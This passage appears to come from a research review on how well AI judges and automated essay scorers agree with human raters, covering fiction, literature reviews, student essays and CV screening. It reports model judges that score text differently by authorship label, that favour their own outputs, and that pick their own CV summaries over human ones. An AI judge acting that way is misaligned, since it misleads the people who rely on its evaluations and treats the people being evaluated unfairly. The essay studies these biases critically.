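The same limit applies to tests of whether a model can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each rater in turn and permits the replacement if the model does well enough against at least half of them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) replaces one member of the panel with a model and checks that agreement doesn't drop. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed about half the time, depending mainly on the task. Passing means the panel's ratings would be much the same with the model on it, which may be enough for a company that only wants cheaper ratings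 of the same kind.

Agreement among a panel's raters can't show that their ratings are worth matching. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, re-examined the summaries in SummEval, which both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers', although both panels' average ratings were reliable. An auditor with only one panel's ratings would have judged the model good or useless depending on which panel it was.

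Norman and colleagues' results suggest that comparing AI judges with a preference panel can miss large differences in their ability to spot correct answers. On MT-Bench, where the criterion is experts' preferences between answers, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o had nearly equal chance-corrected agreement, at 0.49 and 0.45. On JudgeBench, where the criterion is whether an answer is correct, they scored 0.88 and 0.31. The two tests use different items, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

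Finding a model that is right where the panel is wrong requires re-examining the disagreements with better evidence. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) attempts this for hallucination detection. Two of the researchers re-judged selected items, compared notes, and looked at the original labels and the answers of two models. Seeing the models' answers lets people correct their own oversights, but a confident answer may also lead them into error. When the two researchers could not agree, they used a vote among five labels. Two of those labels came from the models, so the models' answers helped determine whether those same answers were counted as correct.

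At least some disputes about code can be checked more directly. One can run the function and see whether the list comes back sorted. To check the "why" in a commit message, one could ask the developer who made the change. Neither check would settle how concise a summary should be, which is the question on which the newer models differed most from the panel.

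## Fiction judged by experts, general readers and models

Checking what a function does can settle some disputes about code, but fiction offers few facts of that kind. Researchers therefore have to check a model's judgement of a story against people's, and the result can depend on which people they ask.

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked experts and general readers to compare pairs of passages. The experts were 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online. Each pair had one passage by a writer from the expert group and one by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and readers didn't know which was which. Both passages were up to 450 words long and imitated the same well-known author, such as Margaret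 Atwood or Han Kang. Writers and models worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

The experts strongly preferred the human passages for writing quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13, while the general readers preferred the AI passages, with an odds ratio of 1.82. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human ones, with odds ratios of 1.87 for the experts and 5.42 for the general readers.

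These ratios look more dramatic than the choices behind them. Each one divides the odds that readers picked the AI passage by the odds that they picked the human one. Since picking one passage means rejecting the other, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. The square root of 0.13 is 0.36, so the experts picked about 36 AI passages for every 100 human ones, or 27% of the time. Converting all the ratios in this way gives these rates for picking the AI passage:

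| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned models | 58% | 70% |
| Match to the author's style, prompted models | 29% | 51% |
| Match to the author's style, fine-tuned models | 74% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test a model as a judge, but suppose one picked the prompted models' passages as better written 57% of the time. Its preference gap would be zero against the general readers and 30 points against the experts, so a researcher would report agreement or a large bias depending only on which group they had recruited. A model that picked those passages 27% of the time would match the experts but would seem biased against AI by 30 points compared with the general readers.

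### Agreement within each group

One reason to favour the experts is that they agreed with each other more than the general readers did. On the writing quality of the prompted passages, the experts' Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers. Two experts picked the same passage about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%. After the models were fine-tuned, kappa was 0.67 for the experts and 0.12 for the general readers.

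It would be a mistake to dismiss the general readers' verdict as noise, because 19 of them judged each prompted pair, compared with three experts. If individual readers agree at a level κ, the average of k readers should correlate with the average of another such panel at about

kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ)

This gives 0.62 for the 19 general readers and 0.68 for the three experts, so the two panels' verdicts are almost equally repeatable. The low kappa shows that general readers have very different tastes. Their average is fairly stable, but it may reflect the views of only a few of them.

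### Better perception or different taste

The argument for trusting the experts is that they notice things other readers miss. Readers recognise a phrase as a cliché only if they have met it many times, and people who read a lot of fiction recognise more clichés. A commercial AI detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, and the more strongly it rated a passage as machine-written, the less the experts liked it. The general readers showed no such dislike. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the density of clichés accounts for 16% of the link between the detector's scores and the experts' choices.

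The experts may also have recognised AI prose and marked it down for that reason. The results for the fine-tuned passages can't rule this out, because those passages had fewer clichés and the detector flagged only 3% of them, so they were presumably harder to recognise. But the experts agreed on about 84% of the pairs containing them, while splitting their picks 58 to 42 between AI and human writing, so they must have been responding to something in the individual passages. That may have been quality, or whatever creative-writing programmes teach people to like. The 28 experts had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own, they were judging their peers' work against a cheap competitor.

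The opposing view is that good writing is whatever its intended readers value, and an expert who dislikes a popular thriller is not one of its intended readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues consider the general readers broadly representative of book buyers. They also cite a New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

Readers value more than one thing, which is a difficulty for this view. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the AI story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of ratings. They also said which story was kitschier, using one of four definitions of kitsch. When kitsch was defined as bad art, readers who called the AI story kitschier enjoyed it more than the human story 29% of the time, compared with 91% for readers who called the human story kitschier. When kitsch was defined by fluency, the pattern reversed, and the figures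 were 80% and 52%. Asking readers which story they enjoyed more therefore doesn't always show which they think is better art.

The two positions predict different reactions when an expert explains an objection to general readers. If they stop enjoying a passage once its clichés are pointed out, the expert had seen a fault that they missed. If they see the clichés and still enjoy the passage, the expert has a different taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked readers to explain their choices in writing, but did not show either group the other's reasons to see whether anyone changed their mind.

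Until somebody runs that test, the sensible baseline depends on what the model is used for. A literary prize that uses a model to sort entries should compare the model's judgements with the jury's, and a shop that uses one to recommend holiday reading should compare them with its customers' judgements. Whoever runs the comparison should choose the baseline before seeing the results, since the prompted passages could support either verdict.

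### Full marks for AI stories

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, did compare a model judge with people. They used 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A mixed group of 115 people and one model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities without knowing who had written them. These are some of the average scores:

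| | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Model, human stories | Model, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

People's scores for the two sets differed significantly on only two of the 11 qualities, elaboration and authenticity, and were higher for the AI stories on both. The model scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities and gave every AI story full marks on six. Tutone and colleagues conclude that the model is strongly biased towards AI stories.

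On creativity, the model rated the AI stories 0.10 points higher than the human ones and people rated them 0.11 points higher, so the gap between their preferences is about zero. Only the model's difference is statistically significant, mainly because its scores hardly vary.

The scores hardly vary because of a ceiling effect, which occurs when so many scores reach the top of the scale that better work can't score higher. The human stories scored 4.90, so the model could not have scored the AI stories more than 0.10 higher. Qualities that the model scored further below the maximum give better evidence of a difference. On novelty, the model scored the AI stories 0.70 points higher than the human stories, while people scored them 0.15 higher.

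Llama gave every AI story the same high score for creativity, a ceiling effect that made its scores useless for ranking them. This doesn't prove that the stories were equally good, or that the model was wrong to rate them highly. The instructions may have contributed to the ceiling effect. People used a scale from poor to excellent, while the model's prompt defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of a quality. A competent story can contain clear evidence of elaboration without being excellent.

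The ceiling also weakens the evidence that the model misjudged individual stories. Its scores for the human stories had rank correlations with people's scores of only 0.23 on creativity and 0.01 on surprise, but scores that are nearly all 5 vary too little to correlate closely with anything. Each story also had only about two human ratings, which further weakens the evidence.

Translation may also have kept the human readers from seeing a real difference between the AI and human stories. Nine in ten of these readers were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian. The models had translated their own stories and Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human ones, so anyone who read in Italian was comparing AI prose with an AI translation of human prose. The two sets of stories also started from different premises, so even a perfect judge might have preferred one set for its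 ideas.

### Literature reviews

Literature reviews, which survey the published work on a topic, don't require a choice between experts and intended readers as judges, because their main readers are researchers who are also experts on the topic. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 105 researchers pairs of anonymous drafts on AI topics familiar to them. When the researchers compared a human draft with an AI draft and judged one more useful, they chose the human draft 77% of the time.

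Zhao and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The human drafts came first with 1669 and GPT-5.2 came second with 1449, which means a human draft should beat one by GPT-5.2 about 78% of the time. When the model Qwen3 235B judged a sample of the same pairs, GPT-5.2 scored 2490 and the human drafts 310. Taken literally, those ratings mean GPT-5.2 would almost never lose to a human draft. Only two of the nine AI systems, GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below the human drafts in Qwen3 235B's judgements.

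Without the human drafts, the judge's ranking of the nine AI systems is almost the same as the experts'. It differs only in swapping two neighbouring pairs, and both swaps move a system from Qwen's own family up a place. So its rankings differ from the experts' mainly on human writing, and a developer who checked it only on AI drafts would have found little wrong.

The experts' verdict on overall usefulness deserves a good deal of weight, because they agreed with each other 86% of the time. They agreed less often about the parts of a review: 64% of the time on structure and 56% on the quality of the research suggestions. Two model judges, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with each other about 74% of the time on both. These figures contradict the paper's text, which reports more agreement between the experts than between the models on these two criteria. Zhao and colleagues attribute the models'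 agreement to a shared preference for surface polish, which is plausible because models often make the same mistakes.

Giving the judge examples of the experts' votes, along with suggestions from human drafts, raised its reported rank correlation with the experts from 0.47 to 0.79. Zhao and colleagues warn that this could entrench mainstream styles and fashionable topics. The improvement shows that a model can learn a chosen group's preferences. Presumably one could train a judge of fiction this way to match either experts or general readers, so its agreement with one group would not show that the group was right.

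### The same text with a different author

In all these comparisons, one set of texts might have been better. Researchers can rule that out by giving a judge the same text twice and changing only the attribution label, which states who or what wrote it. The text's quality cancels out, as it does in the preference gap, but here both scores come from the same judge, so researchers need no human baseline or criterion. If the scores still differ after enough repetitions to average out the noise, only the label can explain the difference. Such a difference is the clearest available evidence that a judge uses authorship, although it does not show which score is correct.

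Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, a revision of their 2025 paper, tested people and models in this way. They took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version better fitted the named style. They saw no labels, true labels or swapped labels, and picked GPT-4's version at these rates:

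| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' by 34.3, in both cases towards the supposed human author. All 13 models showed a larger effect than people did. Some of the difference may arise because people choose less consistently, which reduces the effect of any label.

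The original labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so a preference for the Queneau label could reflect his fame as well as his being human. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with the labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "a human" against "an award-winning AI". The models still favoured the text labelled as human by similar amounts. The repeats did not include people, so their 13.7-point preference for the Queneau label may partly reflect his fame.

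In a second experiment, 14 models each compared Queneau's passages with passages by all 14 models. Swapping the labels changed the chosen text in 32.5% of pairs. Since the models' passages were chosen 25.8 percentage points more often when labelled human, about nine in ten of those changes must have favoured the text labelled human. The models' stated reasons often changed as well. With true labels, one model praised Queneau's Cockney passage for its "extensive phonetic representation", and with swapped labels another called it "nearly incomprehensible".

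One of the styles, the lipogram, can be checked objectively because the text must avoid a chosen letter, here "e". Queneau's translator avoided it, but GPT-4 used it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was labelled correctly, and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it in 12 of 31 trials under the true label and in 6 of 33 under the false one. At least on this exercise, the false label made the models more likely to choose the version that broke the rule, a mistake that counting letters would have prevented.

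The effect is sometimes smaller. Popov (*Same Text, Different Filename*, 2026) asked three current models to score the writing in four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Claude". Compared with a person's name or no name, an AI's name lowered the average score by 0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. When Popov repeated the test with 90 texts written by AI, all three models scored files with human names 0.11 to 0.13 points higher.

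Labels had larger effects on some individual texts than the averages show. Sonnet scored an article about chess 0.77 points higher when the filename named a rival model than when it named nobody, but scored a teaching assignment 0.11 points lower. On the AI-written texts, only about 18% of the variation that labels caused in Sonnet's scores was consistent from one text to the next. Subtracting an average label effect would therefore correct very little of that variation.

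How the model receives the text matters too. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt, where Claude's name raised one text's score by 0.69 points. In a small follow-up with the same text uploaded as a file, the name lowered the score by 0.28 points. An editor can't assume that either figure applies to a journal's own screening software.

Labels can also favour one AI over another. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, found that the name "Claude" raised the scores that three commercial models gave, while "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model had written the text. False names shifted votes by up to 50 percentage points. Reputation may explain this, but it can't explain the label effect that Chae and colleagues found, because their labels named no model. Six of their ten judges scored a selection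 higher than in the blind test when told it was their own, and lower when told it came from another model. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for work labelled as its own.

### When authorship is part of the value

One can accept all these results and still deny that they show a fault, because a work's origin is part of its value. Readers of a memoir reasonably care whether anyone lived through the events in it. Haverals and Martin describe a long-running debate among literary scholars over whether the author should matter to interpretation at all. They also cite an experiment in which people found the same metaphors more meaningful when told that a famous poet had written them than when told that a computer program had. Those people may have been reading the metaphors as a person's words, which is a normal way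 to read a poem.

Whether this defence succeeds depends on what the judge is asked. A judge of originality has good reason to give Queneau more credit, because he thought of telling one story in 99 ways, while GPT-4 got the idea from its prompt. But Haverals and Martin asked which passage better fitted a style, such as Cockney, and Popov asked about the quality of the writing. Changing a passage's label doesn't affect how well it fits a style, and changing its filename doesn't affect how well it is written.

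A second defence is that the author's name is evidence. When a text is hard to judge, a good writer's name makes it more likely that the text is good, and a hurried reader who trusts the name will often be right. Popov cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees rated the same economics paper as more novel, more relevant and more clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. But referees can judge a paper's clarity by reading it, so the name adds little evidence about that. If the journal promises anonymous review, using the name as a proxy for quality is also prohibited, even if laureates do write better papers on average.

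Neither defence explains the scores in Popov's experiment very well. If human authorship added value, or if an author's name were useful evidence, one would expect a label to move the scores of similar texts in roughly the same direction. But Sonnet's scores for Popov's own writing rose for some texts and fell for others with the same rival names attached.

An organisation that wants authorship to count can have the judge score the text without an authorship label and then add credit for authorship separately. Writers could then see how much authorship had counted and object if they thought it was too much. But a judge that recognises AI prose by its style can still favour it or mark it down without the label.

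## Student essays scored by machines and by teachers

Testing organisations were comparing machine and human judgements of writing long before language models existed. For test-takers from some countries, machines and trained human raters gave the same essays noticeably different scores. A program can score people from one country differently even without information about where they come from, because a person's first language affects how they write in English.

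### E-rater and the essays from mainland China

The best-documented case is e-rater, a program that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed and used on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. E-rater is much simpler than a language model. According to Bridgeman (2012), in *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?*, it calculates rates of grammar, spelling and punctuation errors, counts main ideas and supporting points, and measures how long and how common the words are. ETS weighted these features so that their total would predict human raters' scores.

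Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, compared scores from e-rater and human raters by gender, ethnicity and country. According to their summary in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (2014), a collection of ETS studies, they sampled about 3,000 GRE essays giving a view on an issue and another 3,000 analysing an argument. E-rater and the human raters gave most groups nearly the same average score. E-rater scored African American and American Indian men slightly lower than the human raters did, and test-takers from mainland China much higher. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali called the result for China especially puzzling in their summary, because they had found no such difference for other Asian countries, or even for Taiwan, which shares the same language.

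E-rater scored mainland Chinese test-takers' GRE issue essays over half a point (0.60 standard deviations) higher than human raters did, according to figures quoted in *A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on the teacher's website TOEFL Resources. The difference on the TOEFL was 0.25. On that test, e-rater also gave higher scores than human raters to test-takers from Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet.

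ETS researchers suspected that coaching was the cause. Schools in mainland China encouraged students to memorise long passages and reproduce them in the test. A rater who recognised such a passage as slightly off topic might mark it down, while e-rater would score it highly for grammar and structure. This could explain the GRE results if coaching was less common in Taiwan, but that assumption makes the TOEFL results for Taiwan harder to explain.

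The gap could still come from e-rater scoring essays too high or the raters scoring them too low. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* describes an ETS study of GRE essays in which raters treated template text neutrally but e-rater may have scored it too high. If so, at least part of the gap was e-rater's error.

Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, found that human raters seemed to use conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. For example, a rater might give at most 3 out of 6 to any essay that doesn't address the question, however good its grammar. In a weighted sum, good grammar can make up for that fault.

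### Measuring the difference for one group

Testers measure these differences with the standardized mean difference, d. For the essays of one group,

d = (machine's average score − raters' average score) / standard deviation of scores

On one type of GRE argument question, for example, human raters gave an average score of 3.10 and e-rater gave 2.95. The human scores had a standard deviation of 0.88, so d was −0.15/0.88, or −0.17.

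WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* recommends checking each group of students separately and gives a difference of 0.10 between machine and rater scores, in either direction, as an example of a threshold for flagging a problem. The GRE difference for mainland China was six times that. But small groups can exceed the threshold by chance. If machine and rater scores correlate at 0.76, as they did in an early ETS test, a group needs about 190 essays before a difference of 0.10 is twice its standard error.

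Testers usually set a machine's overall average to match the raters', so if the machine scores one group higher than the raters do, it must score others lower. If a group that writes 10% of the essays has a d of 0.60, the other groups must average about −0.07. An auditor who finds a small negative difference for one group should therefore check whether another group has a large positive one.

None of this establishes *differential functioning*, which means that people of equal ability receive different scores because they belong to different groups. For ability θ and groups A and B, it is

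D(θ) = average score of people in A with ability θ − average score of people in B with ability θ

D compares the scores that one evaluator gives to two groups of students with the same ability. A fair evaluator would have a D of zero at every level of ability, which is the fairness criterion of separation applied to scores. The standardized mean difference (d) compares the scores that two evaluators give to the same group. If the machine and the human raters share a bias, d is zero even though both give equally able students different scores depending on their group. To calculate D, researchers need a measure of ability that doesn't come from either evaluator.

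### Irrelevant and missing parts of the construct

A score can be wrong because it counts something other than the skill being tested or because it leaves out part of that skill. Credit for a memorised passage doesn't measure a student's writing ability, because somebody else may have written the passage. E-rater also left out part of the skill. Bridgeman acknowledges that it couldn't evaluate an argument's logic or persuasiveness, and could give a high score to an illogical essay with sound grammar and sophisticated vocabulary. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program built to demonstrate this weakness, which produced incoherent prose that several scoring engines rated highly.

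Bridgeman's defence is that such essays are rare in practice. People who write grammatically usually argue well too, so a machine that measures grammar can predict a rater's score without reading the argument. That is a good defence of average accuracy, but the connection between grammar and argument may be weaker in some groups. Suppose raters give equal weight to language (L) and argument (A), while a machine scores only language. For any group, the difference between them is

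L − (L + A)/2 = (L − A)/2

A machine might score language perfectly but ignore argument, which is half of what the scores are meant to measure. If a group is 0.2 standard deviations above average in language and 0.2 below in argument, its machine and human scores will differ by 0.2. If a group is equally good at both, its scores will not differ, so the machine will look fair to that group even though it ignores argument.

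Memorised text could produce the same 0.2, but the remedy would be different. The tester should find the memorised passages and stop giving credit for them, whereas a person has to read the argument if the machine does not assess it.

### Using a third measure

To find out whether the machine or the raters are more accurate, testers can look at another measure of the same people, such as a different section of the test. Suppose all scores average 0 across test-takers, with a standard deviation of 1. Raters give one language group an average of −0.1 and the machine gives it +0.1, a difference of 0.2.

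ETS reports that GRE writing scores correlate at 0.62 with scores on the verbal section, which tests vocabulary and reading. For standardized scores, the correlation is the slope for predicting one from the other. If the group averages +0.16 standard deviations on the verbal section, its expected writing score is 0.62 × 0.16, or about +0.1. By this measure, the machine scores the group correctly and the raters score it 0.2 too low.

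Suppose university tutors later mark these students' coursework, the marks also correlate at 0.62 with writing scores, and the group's average mark is −0.16. The group's expected writing score is then −0.1, so the raters are right and the machine's score is 0.2 too high.

The machine and raters gave the same scores in both comparisons, so the verdict depends on the third measure. A verbal section doesn't test whether a student can construct an argument, so it may favour a machine that doesn't assess this either. Tutors read the argument, but they may share the raters' dislike of an unfamiliar style. The coursework would be better evidence if the tutors had marked it for content alone, or if the disputed essays differed mainly in their arguments. The calculation also assumes that the two measures are related in this group as they usually are, which may not be true if its members have practised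 reading much more than writing.

ETS studied 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. Researchers scored one test in four ways and checked how often each result came close to the final score on the other test, which was based on at least four human ratings.

| Scoring method | Within half a point | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per essay | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One rater, checked by e-rater | 75.5% | 93.9% |
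| Two raters per essay | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One rater plus e-rater | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Adding e-rater's score to one rater's score improved the prediction at least as much as adding a second rater's score did. Bridgeman reports a similar result for the TOEFL. But the final scores came from raters too, so any bias that raters shared would appear on both occasions and make their scores look more predictive. The results also combine all test-takers, so they can't show whether e-rater or the raters were right about the essays from mainland China.

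ETS decided not to count e-rater's score on the GRE because of the differences between groups, and used it only to check the human rater's score. If the two differed by more than half a point, a second human rater read the essay, and the final score was the average of the two human scores. ETS expected to need a second rater for about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays. The TOEFL did count e-rater's score, so when ETS averaged it with one human rater's, half of any difference between the two went into the test-taker's score.

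### Language models and first languages

Language models can read an argument, so they might avoid e-rater's main omission. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that the models' overall agreement with raters, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Researchers calculate this statistic by dividing the average squared difference between paired scores by the average expected if the scores were paired at random, and subtracting the result from 1.

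The kappa of 0.97 in *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (Oketch, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) is probably misleading. The paper also reports a correlation of only 0.55 between the same model's scores and the raters', and kappa can't exceed the correlation when both are calculated from the same scores. Some of the essays had a maximum score of 3 and others a maximum of 60, so one likely cause is that the researchers pooled them when calculating kappa. Scores paired at random would then differ so much that almost any model would seem to agree with the raters.

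Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, compared groups of writers with different first languages. He fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B on 480 scored essays, then had it score 12,100 TOEFL essays from 2006–07 on other topics, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data include only a band for each essay (low, medium or high), so Gayed compared the model's scores for essays in the same band. The offsets below are in standard deviations within a band, so they aren't directly comparable with d.

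| First language | Model's offset | Essays that raters put in the high band |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61% |
| French | +0.32 | 42% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 42% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 36% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 28% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 32% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 18% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23% |

The model agreed with the raters on 86% of the German speakers' high-band essays but only 52% of the Japanese speakers'. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of the training essays (56 and 52), but their offsets have opposite signs.

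Gayed concludes that the data can't show whether the model is biased or detects real differences in quality within the bands. However, the offsets in the table correlate at 0.94 with the share of essays in the high band, which hints at real differences. A group with many high-band essays probably has better essays within each band too, and a good judge would score them higher.

A rough calculation suggests that this explains only part of the difference. If scores in each region follow a normal curve, essays by the German, French, Spanish and Italian speakers should be about 0.1 points better than those by the Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers in the medium band, and almost no better in the low band. The model's scores differed by 0.33 points in the medium band and 0.21 in the low band. If rater noise accounts for a fifth of the variation in raters' scores, it could add another 0.1 points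 in each band, because the stronger group has more good essays that could land in a lower band by bad luck. Together, the two effects could account for roughly half the difference.

The correlation may also arise because the model has learned that essays with certain signs of German as a first language usually score well, and treats those signs as evidence of quality. A strong Korean writer would then lose marks because other Korean speakers write less well on average, which would make first language a prohibited proxy. Having several new raters score a sample of these essays would help distinguish real differences in quality from the other explanations.

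Gayed also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection. Their model scored German speakers 0.29 standard deviations higher than raters did, the largest difference among four languages. The two studies used different models but the same raters' labels, so any fault in those labels would affect both.

Gayed's offset for Chinese speakers has the opposite sign from e-rater's difference on the TOEFL. ETS researchers noticed a similar reversal when a GPT model scored Asian American students lower than human raters did, according to The Hechinger Report. If e-rater's results were due only to severe human raters, we would expect newer models to score the same groups higher too. The comparison is loose, because the studies used different essays and Gayed's offsets compare languages with one another rather than with exact human scores.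 But it suggests that e-rater's features were part of the cause.

### Recognising a non-native writer

A model could treat non-native writers differently because it detects that they are non-native. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 5,592 essays by American school pupils, 561 of them non-native speakers of English. In a separate session, the model correctly identified the writer's language background 75% to 87% of the time, depending on the topic.

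When GPT-4o guessed correctly, its scores were further from the raters' for non-native writers than for native ones, by 0.21 points on a 6-point scale. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, the non-native writers' scores were slightly more accurate. This looks like evidence that recognising a non-native writer makes the model score them less accurately, but the study's own regression suggests another possibility. It implies these average errors, leaving aside the few essays on which the model was unsure:

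| | Model guessed native | Model guessed non-native |
|---|---|---|
| Native writers | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native writers | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The errors were larger for essays that seemed non-native, even when a native speaker had written them. GPT-4o may be worse at scoring some kinds of English, whoever writes them. That doesn't easily explain why the increase was about twice as large for non-native writers, although their essays may also have contained more of the features that led to errors.

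The pattern also varied by topic. It was significant on three of the six topics and reversed on another, and two-thirds of the non-native writers had written on a single topic. Yang and colleagues don't say whether a positive error means the score is too high or too low, so it is unclear whether these writers gained or lost marks. They cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly by first language. Researchers could test recognition directly by scoring the same essay with different statements about the writer's first language, as Haverals and Martin did with authorship.

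Oketch and colleagues compared closed models, such as GPT-4, with open ones that anyone can download, on 2,466 exam essays by learners of English. Eight models had similar average errors for Asian and non-Asian writers, and for writers aged 25 or under and those over 25. The exceptions were commentaries and suggestions, where the differences reached 5%. Open and closed models did about equally well.

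Such broad groups can hide large differences. In Gayed's results, German and Korean speakers are 0.89 standard deviations apart, but the average for Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Telugu speakers is only 0.26 from the average for the other six groups. Similar errors for two groups also don't show that a model scores either group well. A model that gave every essay the same mark would have equal average errors for any two groups of equal average quality.

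### AI essays that outscore students' essays

Oketch and colleagues also had five models score essays written by people and by five models. The scoring models gave the AI essays a higher average in 24 of the 25 comparisons. The human writers were school pupils and learners of English, so the AI essays may well have been better. No human rater scored the AI essays, so these results can't show whether the models overrated them.

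AI essays can outscore students' essays even when people score them. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed the scores that three students of Korean language and literature gave to 6 essays by Korean school pupils and 24 by four language models. The AI essays averaged 71.79 out of 100, and the pupils' essays 53.44.

The readers scored 16 criteria separately, so Park and Han could work out where the difference came from. Spelling and other writing conventions contributed 4.72 points and a suitably formal style contributed 3.47, together making up 45% of the total. Every reader gave every AI essay full marks for conventions, and 70 of the 72 style ratings were also at the maximum. Pupils did better on creativity of content (by 3.06 points), natural Korean phrasing (1.18) and creativity of expression (0.75).

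The rubric therefore explains much of the AI essays' lead, but they would still be about 10 points ahead without those two formal criteria. Expression was worth half the marks, compared with 10 out of 45 in the official Korean framework the readers had adapted. Giving it less weight wouldn't help the pupils much, because the AI essays led by a similar proportion of the available marks on content and by a larger proportion on organisation. Giving more weight to creativity and natural phrasing would help them, but the readers agreed much less about these than about the total. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the reliability of their combined scores was 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing.

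The sample is also very small, with only two pupils' essays from each of the three school levels. The pupils' scores varied so much that the standard error of their average is nearly 5 points. The AI essays outscored the pupils' by 24.75 points at elementary level and 8.63 at high-school level. The readers weren't fully blind either. They had helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch were by AI, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. A reader who thought a pupil had written an essay may have given it more credit for creativity.

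Scoring spelling is reasonable when a teacher wants to know what pupils can do unaided. But if only some pupils use AI, full marks for spelling may just show which ones used it.

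## Job applications written and screened by AI

Like teachers grading essays, employers have trouble telling whether a polished application letter came from a careful applicant or a chatbot, and another model may read the letter before they do. Employers care about the letter mainly for what it reveals about the applicant, so a model can select the wrong person even when it correctly judges which letter is better.

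*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favour CVs they helped to write. It used 2,245 CVs that job seekers in 24 occupations wrote before language models were in wide use. Nine models each read every CV without the summary at the top and wrote a new one of 30 to 80 words, a typical length for the human summaries. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

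Eight of the nine models favoured their own summaries. Xu and colleagues measure this preference as the rate at which a model picks its own summary minus the rate at which it picks the human one. After adjusting for features of the text, they found a preference of 67% to 82% for the larger models. GPT-4o's 82% means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The preference was 28% for Mistral 7B, 12% for Llama 3.2 3B and zero for Llama 3.2 1B.

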